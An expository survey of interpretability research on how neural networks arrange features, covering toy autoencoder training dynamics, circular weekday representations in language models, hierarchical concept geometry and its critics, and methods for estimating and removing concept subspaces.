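Correlations in the data shape the early training of a linear autoencoder with equal importances. At this stage, the weights are small and the errors are nearly as large as the inputs. With the biases set to the average inputs, Φ is about −2Σ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The part of W along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue s grows like e^{2st}. If the matrix K for the days of the week were such a covariance matrix, the days would first acquire a common part, then spread out into a circle, and later add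 the faster waves.

The flow changes both the eigenvalues of M and its eigenspaces. For a unit eigenvector u_e with an eigenvalue λ_e that no other eigenvector shares,

dλ_e/dt = u_e·(dM/dt)u_e = −2λ_e (u_e·Φu_e).

The rate is proportional to λ_e, so an eigenvalue of zero stays zero. If all the feature vectors start in a plane, they stay in it under this flow, no matter how much leaving it would reduce the loss.

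The rotation takes one more step. Let u_f be a unit eigenvector with a different eigenvalue λ_f. Differentiating Mu_e = λ_eu_e and taking the inner product with u_f gives

u_f·(dM/dt)u_e = (λ_e − λ_f) u_f·(du_e/dt).

By the flow equation, the left side is −(λ_e + λ_f) u_f·Φu_e. Therefore

u_f·(du_e/dt) = (λ_e + λ_f)/(λ_f − λ_e) × (u_f·Φu_e).

Ivanov and colleagues state the corresponding formula for projectors twice, once with λ_e − λ_f in the denominator and once with λ_f − λ_e. The λ_f − λ_e version, which they prove, is correct. A 2×2 example confirms this. M starts as a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, and Φ has zeros on its diagonal and a small number c in both off-diagonal positions. After a short time t, the off-diagonal entries of M are −3ct, and the leading eigenvector has turned from (1, 0) to about (1, −3ct). The correct formula gives this rate, −3c, while the other gives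 +3c. The same wrong sign appears in their formula for how features move between eigenspaces, which reverses the direction of every transfer.

The eigenspaces of F turn in the same direction, with 2√(λ_eλ_f) in place of λ_e + λ_f. In both matrices, eigenspaces with nearly equal coefficients turn fastest for a given Φ because the denominator is small.

### Why symmetric groups stay symmetric

Suppose that some reordering of the features, such as moving every day of the week forward by one, leaves M unchanged. Suppose also that it leaves the loss unchanged for any weights, which requires the frequencies, importances, correlations and biases to be the same after the reordering. Then Φ has the same symmetry as M, and so does dM/dt = −(MΦ + ΦM). Gradient flow therefore changes entries of M by the same amount if the reordering maps one to the other, which preserves the symmetry.

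For a pentagon, this leaves three numbers to track during training: the squared length of the features, the inner product between neighbours, and the inner product between more distant features. The pentagon's strata stay fixed while their eigenvalues change.

The argument shows only that a perfectly symmetric group remains symmetric. It does not explain how symmetry arises from random initial weights, which are not symmetric, or show that small deviations from symmetry die out.

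Ivanov and colleagues call a configuration a spectral fixed point if Φ commutes with every projector of M. The terms u_f·Φu_e are then zero, so the eigenspaces stop rotating. This condition is weaker than stability, although they present it as the stability of capacity saturation. The eigenvalues can still drift, and even a configuration that has stopped moving altogether need not be a minimum.

Two features in a plane are enough to show this. Let both have the same vector, with squared length ½, and let each input contain one of them with value 1. With biases fixed at zero, both outputs are ½, so the sum of squared errors is ¼ + ¼ = ½. Lengthening or shortening both vectors equally only increases it, and by symmetry gradient flow does not move them. The arrangement is a tight frame on a line, and it saturates capacity because each feature has D_i = ½ and W has rank 1. But if an angle θ opens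 between the two vectors, the error becomes

¼ + ¼ cos² θ,

which is lower for any small angle. The slightest noise is enough to start the separation.

### Plateaus and jumps

A small angle in this example grows exponentially, so the loss can stay almost flat for a long time and then drop quickly. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their toy networks, where the D_i of individual features stayed near one value and then jumped to another as the loss suddenly fell. Since D_i is ‖W_i‖² divided by the feature's mean eigenvalue, such a jump can come from a change in the length of W_i, from drifting eigenvalues or from a feature moving between eigenspaces. Ivanov and colleagues separate the last two in their equations, but do not establish which of them causes the jumps.

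Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, connected the plateaus to regular polygons formed by the feature vectors. They derived an exact formula for the loss of the autoencoder with two hidden dimensions when each input has exactly one active feature. They proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the gradient is zero, if the vectors have the right length and the biases the right value. Any features without a corner in the polygon have no vector.

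| Shape | Vector length | Bias | Coefficient of F | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 2 | ½ |
| Pentagon | 1.17 | −0.28 | 3.42 | ⅖ |
| Hexagon | 1.32 | −0.62 | 5.23 | ⅓ |

The coefficients grow faster than the number of features because the vectors also become longer. The extra length compensates for the negative bias, which removes interference but erases weak signals. In the hexagon, the network outputs zero for any feature value below about 0.35.

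Chen and colleagues trained networks with six features, starting the weights near a square. The loss fell through a series of plateaus, which matched the loss values of the critical points they had classified. In one common sequence, the weights went from squares to a pentagon, and then to a pentagon with a positive bias for the sixth feature, so that the network output that feature's average value.

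Training did not move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon has a lower loss (0.048, compared with 0.062 for the better pentagon). Chen and colleagues compared this with Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights after a given number of examples. In Bayesian learning, the most probable shape changed from a pentagon to a hexagon at 600 to 700 examples. They suggest that the two shapes may be too far apart, or separated by too high a barrier, for gradient descent to move from one to the other.

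## Clusters of features in language models

To look for clusters in a language model, researchers must estimate its feature vectors and then decide what counts as a group. The main search so far grouped vectors that point in similar directions, but such groups are not necessarily orthogonal to the vectors outside them.

### Grouping dictionary vectors

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found the circular representations of the days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B by grouping the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders. A training penalty keeps most of these vectors inactive on any one input.

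If a model represents some quantity as a point on a circle, two dictionary vectors are enough to span the circle's plane, but nearly every input would need both. The sparsity penalty is lower when many vectors are spread around the circle and each point uses only the few nearest to it. Neighbouring vectors have a high cosine similarity, so grouping the dictionary by similarity should put the circle's vectors in the same group. Engels and colleagues tried this on artificial data with two circles in orthogonal planes. The active dictionary vectors lay almost exactly in one plane or the other, and the grouping recovered both circles.

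For layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they divided about 25,000 dictionary vectors into 1,000 groups with spectral clustering, an algorithm that cuts a network of similarities into pieces. Mistral's dictionary for layer 8 had 65,536 vectors, too many for this algorithm. They instead linked each vector to the two most similar ones, deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set of vectors as a group. This gave about 2,700 groups of between 2 and 1,000 vectors.

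To inspect a group, the researchers ran text through the autoencoder, kept only that group's vectors in the reconstruction, and discarded inputs that activated none of them. They then plotted the reconstructed activations along their principal components. Of about 500 groups in GPT-2, they singled out three, in which the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century lay on circles. Of about 2,000 groups in Mistral, only those for the days and the months were obviously interesting and clearly needed more than one dimension. Mistral's circles also included some other points, such as "winter" between December and January.

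Engels and colleagues do not know why they found so few structured groups of features. The other groups may have structure that nobody recognised or that spans more than two dimensions, or the grouping method may have missed it. A circle is also much easier to spot in a two-dimensional plot than a four-dimensional shape, so the low count is weak evidence that structured groups are rare.

### What a similarity threshold guarantees

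Engels and colleagues propose a version of the superposition hypothesis in which an activation is a sum of many sparse features, each with its own low-dimensional subspace. Any two of these subspaces are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of a unit vector from one and a unit vector from the other is never above some small δ. Mistral's activation space has 4,096 dimensions, so it can hold at most 2,048 exactly orthogonal planes. Engels and colleagues prove that if small overlaps are allowed, the number of planes that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. But when there are more planes than can be exactly orthogonal, they can't all be separate eigenspaces of the frame operator F.

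They argue that the grouping finds nearly orthogonal subspaces by construction, because vectors from different groups have a cosine below the threshold, but this doesn't guarantee that the groups span nearly orthogonal subspaces. For example, suppose three unit vectors lie in a plane at 0°, 58° and 119°. The first two have a cosine of 0.53, and the third has a cosine of about −0.48 with the first and 0.48 with the second. A threshold of 0.5 groups the first two and leaves out the third, even though it lies in the plane they span.

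Engels and colleagues prove a more careful bound in their appendix. If all the vectors have inner products of at most δ, the subspaces spanned by sets of d vectors overlap by at most δd/(1 − δd). For planes (d = 2) and δ = 0.5, the denominator is zero, so the bound guarantees nothing. The method therefore groups vectors by similarity, and they did not measure the angles between the subspaces the groups span.

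The method used for Mistral would also miss the opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons of the toy networks. The cosines between their features are all well below the 0.5 threshold, so the method would leave each feature ungrouped. It does find the circle of days, because the autoencoder covers that circle with many similar vectors.

### Does a circle need two dimensions?

Latitude and longitude also fill a plane, but one can treat them as two separate quantities. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that never occur together. A continuous circle is not reducible. For any choice of axes, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values, and no line passes through more than two points of the circle.

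Real activations are noisy, so each of the two conditions becomes a score. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over 1,000 rotations, and it is zero if one of those rotations makes them independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points inside a narrow band around some line. A feature that needs two dimensions should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

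Multiplying the scores together ranked the days of the week 9th among the 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the years 15th and the months 28th. Another way of combining the scores ranked the months 105th. The scores help decide which plots to look at first, but some groups with no recognisable shape scored higher than the circles.

The strict definition is also problematic for the days of the week. If their representations occupied exactly seven equally frequent points, a line through any two of them would contain two sevenths of the inputs, and the feature would count as reducible. Whether the feature counts as irreducibly two-dimensional under this definition therefore depends on whether any representations lie between those points.

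### Changing the day inside the model

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B scored 29 and 143. GPT-2 small also has the circles but scored only 8 and 10, so a circle in the activations does not imply that the model can calculate with it.

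In the two larger models, they fitted a circle to the activations at the word for the starting day. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

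Interventions using the plane found by grouping dictionary vectors also worked. The measure was the original answer's score minus the new answer's, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. In layer 8 of Mistral, the dictionary plane gave −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. When both were taken from layer 8 and applied in layer 6, the dictionary plane gave −2.32, while the fitted circle had almost no effect.

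These experiments show that the plane contains enough information about the starting day for this task. They do not show that other features stay out of the plane, because the intervention replaced the rest of the activation with an average. They also do not show how the model adds two days to Monday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work by Feucht and others in which a model represented a cyclic concept as a circle but did not use the circle for the calculation. According to the title of that later work, Llama uses base-10 addition instead. The two findings are compatible if the circle identifies the starting day and later layers do the arithmetic in another form.

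### Seven points or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues also looked for activations that fell between those for the days. In layer 30 of Mistral, phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta and colleagues tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that the days are seven separate states arranged in a circle. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days. When they moved an activation along this curve in layer 2, activations in later layers changed little near each day and rapidly between days. Earlier work had found a smooth change along the curve, but only when the intervention came close to the output. Part of the stepwise pattern comes from the seven weekday tokens in the output, but a weaker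 version remained after they removed the tokens' contribution.

The time of day had its own direction. In sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days, changing the time shifted the activation around the circle of days by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step along the part of the difference between late and early times that lay outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

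The main direction for clock time made an angle of 88° with the plane of the days. Unlike the similarity threshold, this angle measures orthogonality, but it is unremarkable on its own because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions makes an angle of about 88.7° with any given plane. The interventions are better evidence of separation because they show that the two parts of the activation have different effects.

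Activations for sentences that were uncertain between two days did not fill the gaps either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed near the line from the centre of the circle to one of the two days, and moved towards the centre as the stated odds became more even.

In 32,799 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday, activations for the same day had a typical spread within the plane of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other days. The preceding text shifted all seven days by roughly the same amount in the same direction, and subtracting this common shift reduced the spread to 0.23 times the radius. The days therefore keep their arrangement across contexts. But the shift also means that they are not a cluster in the strict sense. If they were orthogonal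 to all other features, the preceding text could not move activations within the plane.

### Why superposition is not a full explanation

In GPT-2 and Mistral, the vectors for the days of the week follow the order of the calendar. If features overlapped only because the space is too small, it would not matter which ones overlapped as long as the total interference on each stayed low, and swapping the vectors for Monday and Thursday would make the packing no worse. A list of features describing when each is active would omit this order. The full table of inner products would include it, but for Mistral's dictionary that table has more than four billion entries and does not explain the order by itself.

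In 2024 it was unclear whether one theory could explain all such arrangements or whether each needed its own. Co-occurrence in text has since explained the circles of months and the maps of places (see the previous section). The 2026 paper *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* extends this kind of explanation to hierarchies of concepts.

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that some dictionary vectors form approximate parallelograms, such as "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". They also found that features that occur together lie closer to one another than chance predicts, which is further evidence of similarity groups.

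Their result on eigenvalues is more directly relevant to the projector model. The eigenvalues of the cloud of dictionary vectors follow a power law. Apart from a constant factor and the subtraction of the average vector, these are the eigenvalues of F for the dictionary. A few large groups of features with a common coefficient would produce plateaus in the eigenvalues, which a power law doesn't have. Many small clusters with different coefficients could still produce a power law.

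### Categories and hierarchies

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derive orthogonality from a requirement about meaning and then test it. Their theory concerns the last step of a language model, where each word y in the vocabulary has a vector g(y) and the probability of y as the next word is proportional to exp(ℓ·g(y)) for the final activation ℓ. (Strictly, the vocabulary consists of tokens, some of which are parts of words.) Adding a vector v to ℓ changes the log odds of y₁ over y₀ by

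v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

They require that a vector for "animal" make animal words more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds, or between any other kinds of animal. By this formula, all animal words must then have the same inner product with the vector. A suitable choice of origin makes the inner product zero for all other words. Call the vector ℓ_animal, and scale it so that the common inner product equals ‖ℓ_animal‖². Their main theorem then gives

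ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus an orthogonal part that distinguishes mammals from other animals. The difference between the vectors for "bird" and "mammal" is also orthogonal to the vector for "animal". The vectors for the values of a category, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a simplex, though not necessarily a regular one.

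This arrangement differs from the clusters in the toy networks. The orthogonal subspaces contain differences between concepts, with one subspace for each branching of the hierarchy. The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" overlap because both contain ℓ_animal. Even if the theory held exactly, ℓ_mammal would have components in several of these subspaces, whereas spectral localization requires each feature vector to lie in one eigenspace.

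### The whitened inner product

The angles between word vectors are partly arbitrary. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by the inverse transpose of A leaves all probabilities unchanged, but it changes the angles. Park and colleagues fix the choice by whitening. If γ(y) is the original vector of word y, they use

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ),

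where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix over the vocabulary. After this step, the word vectors vary equally in every direction.

In the terms of frame theory, whitening turns the vocabulary into a tight frame. For N words,

Σ_y g(y) g(y)ᵀ = N·I,

whatever the original vectors were. The frame operator of the whitened words has a single eigenspace, and each word lies in it. Capacity saturation and spectral localization therefore hold automatically and contain no information about the model. Any evidence of separate subspaces has to come from the grouping of words into concepts.

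### The WordNet tests

Park and colleagues took their concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They used the 593 noun and 364 verb concepts with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B. For each concept they estimated a vector from 70% of its words, using a method that favours directions along which these words have nearly the same value.

The remaining words' projections onto this vector were about as large as the theory predicts, while those of random words were close to zero. Shuffling the vectors among the words brought the remaining words' projections close to zero too. So related words share a component that random groups of words lack.

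Adding the vector for "animal" minus "plant" raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, and lowered the log odds of reptile words over mammal words by an average of 0.06. The second change had a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs, so the vector left those odds nearly unchanged on average but not for every pair.

The orthogonality test measured the cosine between each parent concept's vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors. This cosine was close to zero for most concepts in Gemma 2B, and results for Llama 3 8B were similar.

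### The objection from random groups

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that such results are nearly unavoidable after whitening in a space with thousands of dimensions. They repeated the analysis with emotion words and with five nonsense categories, each a list of about 100 unrelated objects. The plots showed much the same orthogonality and simplices as those for animals. Animal categories also showed this geometry when the word vectors came from a random, untrained matrix.

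A small example of theirs shows why. Suppose there are at least as many dimensions as words and the words a, b, c, d, e and f have orthogonal vectors of length 1. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". The vector for a concept that satisfies Park and colleagues' scaling rule is the average of its words, so ℓ_blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and ℓ_lant = a. Then

ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

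The theorem also holds for meaningless categories. (The post by Golechha and colleagues uses the sum a + b + c instead of the average, which gives −2, but the argument works with the correct scaling.) Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 entries but its activations have only 2,048 dimensions, so its word vectors cannot all be orthogonal. Random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are still nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of only 0.02.

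The critics first raised the objection in a shorter post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, and Park's online reply seems to address that version. Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and pointed to new ones in a revised paper. Park also noted that the plot of joy and sadness had not used an estimated vector for joy. With an estimated vector, the cosine between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy was 0.68, so the two were far from orthogonal.

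High dimension alone does not explain why the cosine between the parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors is near zero. If the child and parent vectors were only orthogonal and equally long, that cosine would be −0.71. Park and colleagues did find values far from zero when they paired children with randomly chosen parents. In the example with bleggs, the cosine is zero because the child's word is also one of the parent's words. Shuffled word vectors gave a cosine near zero for the same reason.

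To remove this effect, Park and colleagues drew a separate random 70% of the words for each concept. The cosine stayed near zero for the real vectors but moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. One can roughly reproduce this baseline with orthogonal word vectors and plain averages. If the parent has r times as many words as the child, the cosine is

−0.3/√(r − 0.4),

or −0.19 for r = 3. The 0.3 is the share of the child's words that are missing from the parent's sample. With the real vectors, those missing words still project onto the parent's vector about as far as the others do, which brings the cosine back to zero.

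The reply therefore counters the claim that any grouping of words would do equally well. But the split test, like the projections of held-out words, largely measures whether related words share a component. Given that component and the scaling rule, the orthogonality of parent and difference follows almost automatically, so although it is real, it is not independent evidence that training separates concepts into subspaces.

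The simplices are even weaker evidence, because any three points that are not on a line form a triangle and any four that are not in a plane form a tetrahedron. In 2,048 dimensions, estimated vectors for four categories will practically always form a tetrahedron. In reply, Park defends the polytopes as a consequence of the definition and concedes that the words of each category are somewhat dispersed around the corners. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes triangles of three languages and tetrahedra of four under the same whitened inner product. It also reports that similar languages lie closer together, which is more informative because a simplex does not imply it.

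Later work on hierarchies relies less on orthogonality. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) infers which concepts contain others from how strongly each concept's vector projects onto attribute directions. Its predictions matched WordNet with an F1 score of up to 77.1 out of 100 and did better than random baselines and simple averages. This shows that the vectors contain information about the hierarchy, but it doesn't show that the hierarchy's levels occupy orthogonal subspaces.

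Park and colleagues' method also works only in the final layer and for concepts with single-token names. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the study of hierarchies to multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth", by learning a linear map from a concept's activation in an earlier layer to its parent concept's activation in a later layer.

### Measuring localization in a language model

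None of these results tests spectral localization. Ivanov and colleagues measured it only in toy networks, and Engels, Park, Gupta, and their respective colleagues did not compute the shares p_{i,e} for language models.

The calculation would be simple for a sparse autoencoder. The dictionary vectors would form the columns of W, and one would find the eigenspaces of F and see how each vector divides among them. The result would be harder to interpret, because F also depends on the size of the dictionary. If an autoencoder covers a circle with 10 evenly spaced unit vectors, the plane containing the circle has coefficient 5. If a larger autoencoder uses 100 vectors for the same circle, the coefficient is 50, although the language model has not changed.

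The sum of the D_i would not answer this question either, because it is close to its maximum even for random vectors. The formula given earlier puts it at 94% of the maximum for 65,536 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the size of Mistral's dictionary. One would have to compare the shares of individual vectors with those in a random dictionary of the same size, and check that the result does not depend on how one pools neighbouring eigenvalues.

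## Estimating a concept's subspace from activations

Computing the frame operator F of a large model requires estimating a dictionary of feature vectors, so many researchers start from a concept instead. They collect activations from inputs that differ in the concept, find the directions along which these activations vary, and build a projector onto the span of those directions.

### From class means to a projector

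Suppose the concept is the language of a text, with three possible values, and the activation space has three dimensions. Averaging the activations for each language gives three class means:

μ₁ = (1, 0, 4), μ₂ = (0, 1, 4), μ₃ = (−1, −1, 4).

The third coordinate is the same for every language, so it does not help to tell them apart. The average of the three means is (0, 0, 4), and subtracting it, a step called centring, leaves

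(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (−1, −1, 0).

These vectors add up to zero and span a plane. In general, C class means span at most C − 1 dimensions after centring.

The next step is to find mutually orthogonal unit vectors that span the plane and make them the columns of a matrix U. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorization, finds such vectors and orders them by how widely the means spread along them. The projector is then P = UUᵀ:

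```
U =   1/√2    1/√2        P =   1   0   0
      1/√2   -1/√2              0   1   0
       0       0                0   0   0
```

Replacing each activation x by x − Px removes the plane and moves all three class means to (0, 0, 4).

Without centring, the three means span the whole space and P is the identity matrix, so removing the "language subspace" would delete the entire activation. Keeping only the two leading directions does not help, because these are the common offset and (1, 1, 0). The squared third coordinates add up to 48, compared with a spread of 3 along (1, 1, 0) and 1 along (1, −1, 0). The first two languages differ only along (1, −1, 0), so they project onto the same point.

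Centring also matters for probes. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict each token's log-probability, which averaged −6.93. The probe's constant term could move by only about 1.5 during training. With uncentred activations, the weights made up some of the difference by pointing along the average activation, a direction unrelated to the concept.

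Treating the three centred means as feature vectors gives a frame operator F with eigenvalues 3 and 1, whereas P has eigenvalue 1 on the whole plane. A concept's projector therefore has no coefficient that measures crowding. The eigenvalues of F do not count features per dimension here either, because they grow whenever the class means move further apart. The projector also depends on the labels and the data, since a fourth language could add a dimension without any change to the model. Researchers estimate each concept's projector separately, so the subspaces of two concepts may overlap, whereas the eigenspaces of F are always orthogonal.

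### Does the subspace contain the concept?

Naowarat and colleagues define a concept subspace simply as the span of some set of vectors, so any subspace qualifies, and they use four measurements to tell good ones from bad:

- retention is a classifier's accuracy on the concept when it sees only the part of each activation inside the subspace;
- leakage is its accuracy when it sees only what remains after removal of the subspace;
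- purity is the error rate for a second concept inside the subspace;
- interference is the error rate for the second concept after removal.

A subspace contains its concept if retention is high and leakage is low. It excludes the other concept if purity is high and interference is low.

They compared five estimators. Logistic regression uses the span of a trained classifier's weights. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds directions along which the classes are far apart relative to the variation within each class. The third uses the class means, the fourth uses the covariance between activations and labels, and the fifth is LEACE. For each, they estimated the subspace on one part of the data, trained the classifiers on another and tested them on a third. The concepts were gender and profession in BERT, and speech sounds (phones) and speakers in the speech model HuBERT. The table gives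 retention and leakage in percent.

| Concept | Always guessing the commonest value | Full activation | Logistic regression | Class means | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.5 | 99.1 | 99.3 / 98.7 | 99.2 / 58.2 | 99.3 / 58.6 |
| Profession | 30.0 | 74.7 | 77.7 / 63.8 | 72.2 / 29.8 | 76.0 / 30.0 |
| Phone | 7.8 | 87.8 | 87.0 / 85.6 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 82.6 / 29.6 |
| Speaker | 2.7 | 79.9 | 47.3 / 63.0 | 18.1 / 54.3 | 48.9 / 54.4 |

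The subspace mentioned earlier, which left out so much gender information, was estimated with logistic regression. With LEACE, one would instead conclude that a single direction holds nearly all of that information. High retention alone is weak evidence, because in a version of BERT fine-tuned to classify professions, a random subspace retained the profession as well as the full activation did, with 84.1% accuracy.

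A two-dimensional example shows why the estimators differ. Suppose the means of two classes differ by (1, 1), and the variance within each class is 1 horizontally and 9 vertically. Separation here means the difference between the class means divided by the standard deviation within a class.

| Method | Readout direction | Direction removed | Separation inside | Separation after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
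| Class means | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.63 | 0 |
| LDA | (9, 1) | (9, 1) | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| LEACE | (9, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.05 | 0 |

LDA favours the horizontal axis because it is less noisy, but removing its direction leaves part of the difference between the means. Removing the difference itself leaves nothing for a linear classifier, but reading along it lets in more noise. LEACE combines the better half of each by using a projector that is not symmetric:

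```
P =   0.9   0.1
      0.9   0.1
```

This matrix computes 0.9a + 0.1b from a vector (a, b) and places the result along (1, 1). The measured results follow the same pattern. For all four concepts, LEACE's retention is within 0.1 percentage points of LDA's, and its leakage equals that of the covariance method, whose subspace is the span of the centred class means.

LEACE guarantees zero leakage only on the data used to estimate the subspace. The phone and speaker results in the table show how much can leak on new data. Speakers were especially hard because the 40 test speakers did not appear in the estimation data. Estimating a 40-dimensional subspace from 1,172 speakers instead of 40 reduced leakage from 54.4% to 39.7% and raised retention from 48.9% to 60.9%. Leakage fell to 3.7% when the subspace took up 700 of HuBERT's 768 dimensions, but a classifier could then recognise phones inside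 the "speaker subspace" with an error rate of just 13.9%.

The BERT subspaces also overlap. Removing LEACE's profession subspace raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%, while removing the gender subspace barely affected profession. Naowarat and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the subspaces' different dimensions, since a single gender direction cannot cover much of a subspace for 28 professions.

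### Language subspaces in larger models

*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap between retention and containment in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using mathematics problems in eleven languages. One estimator captures stable offsets between languages by applying singular value decomposition to the centred language means, which gives at most ten dimensions. The other looks for directions in which translation repeatedly shifts the activations for the same problem. It subtracts from each activation the average over all translations of that problem, scales the remainders to equal length, and takes their principal components.

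The share of a translation's effect that a subspace captures is ‖Uᵀv‖²/‖v‖², where v is the difference between the activations for the same problem in two languages. On a second set of problems, ten dimensions captured 24–45% with the first method and 30–46% with the second in the middle layers where this share was lowest. Ten principal components computed without language labels captured more than the language means in two of the four models. Many of the directions that distinguish languages are therefore directions along which activations vary a lot.

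Removing the ten language dimensions reduced the accuracy of an existing language classifier to 24–36% in three models, but a new classifier trained on the edited activations was still more than 99.7% accurate. For the mean-based subspace, the new classifier's accuracy must be partly due to the change of data. On the problems used to estimate the subspace, removing all ten dimensions makes the language means identical, and no linear classifier can separate classes with identical means. On the new problems, the means must still have differed in other directions.

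How editing a subspace affects a model's answers is a separate question. In Qwen2.5-7B, weakening ten dimensions in the middle layers and strengthening them near the output raised accuracy from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the model often switched language, so the share of answers that were both correct and in the requested language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. A one-dimensional edit raised this share to 64.2%, although Punglia and colleagues chose that edit using the same problems they used to report its results.

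Interventions can also provide positive evidence. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) estimates a subspace from prompts for 34 relations, such as a country and its capital. Restoring only the activation's component in this subspace recovered most of the performance lost when the prompt was corrupted, and swapping in the component for another relation redirected the model's predictions. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) is more selective in finding a subspace for steering. It centres activations on the average of the class means, then looks for directions in which one class has large activations and the others stay near zero.

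### Estimating subspaces without labels

Principal component analysis needs no labels, but its components are orthogonal by construction, so their orthogonality is not evidence that a model separates concepts. Researchers must also find out what each component does. In *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) computed 30 components for each of six language models and ranked them by how well a linear formula predicted the answer's coordinate on a component from the coordinates of the question and the separator. On a task that matched people with sports, perturbing the top three components changed Pythia-12B's answer in every trial, compared with 10% for the bottom three. On a task about products and companies, the same perturbations changed Gemma 3 27B's answer in only 9% and 6% of trials.

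*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduces block-sparse featurizers, which learn many small subspaces at once. They describe each activation with a few blocks of b vectors, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses a few single vectors. All the vectors in a chosen block are available together, so a circle needs only one block of two vectors instead of many separate vectors.

In the simplest variant the vectors within a block are orthonormal, so each block has a projector P_g. The featurizer computes P_g x for every block, keeps the k blocks with the largest results and sets the others to zero. Apart from a common scale factor, the reconstruction is

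x̂ = Σ P_g x, summed over the k chosen blocks.

Training adjusts the blocks to minimise the squared difference between x and x̂. The length of P_g x measures how strongly the concept is present, and the position of P_g x inside the block indicates which version of the concept is present. Unlike most sparse autoencoders, the featurizer does not use a ReLU, because a ReLU would cut off part of each subspace.

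The sum resembles the projector model, but the input determines which projectors appear in it, and none has its own coefficient. If two chosen blocks overlap, x̂ includes their common part twice, so training discourages overlap much more between blocks that are often active together than between blocks that never are.

### Tests on known shapes and vision models

Fel and colleagues first tested the featurizers on artificial activations, each a sum of points on a few known shapes, such as lines, circles and spheres. They matched each shape to one block and measured how much of the shape's variance the block reconstructed. Three featurizer variants scored between 0.93 and 0.97 out of 1, compared with about 0.53 for a sparse autoencoder. They let the autoencoder pool its best directions, up to the size of one block, according to Fel, Kowal and Byun's summary, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision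 Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports an independent test with 128 shapes in 128 dimensions, with four active at a time. The blocks scored 0.77 and the sparse autoencoder 0.36. Grouping the autoencoder's vectors after training raised its score to as much as 0.65. When certain shapes tended to occur together, the best grouping method scored 0.59, but the blocks still scored 0.77.

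This test also revealed two failures. Some shapes split between two blocks that became nearly orthogonal during training, with each block capturing a different part of the shape. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent this. In other cases, a three-dimensional block merged up to three unrelated one-dimensional features. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced splitting by making overlapping blocks compete during training, which raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90. They had no working remedy for merging. A learned block therefore may not correspond to one concept, and two orthogonal blocks may belong to the same concept.

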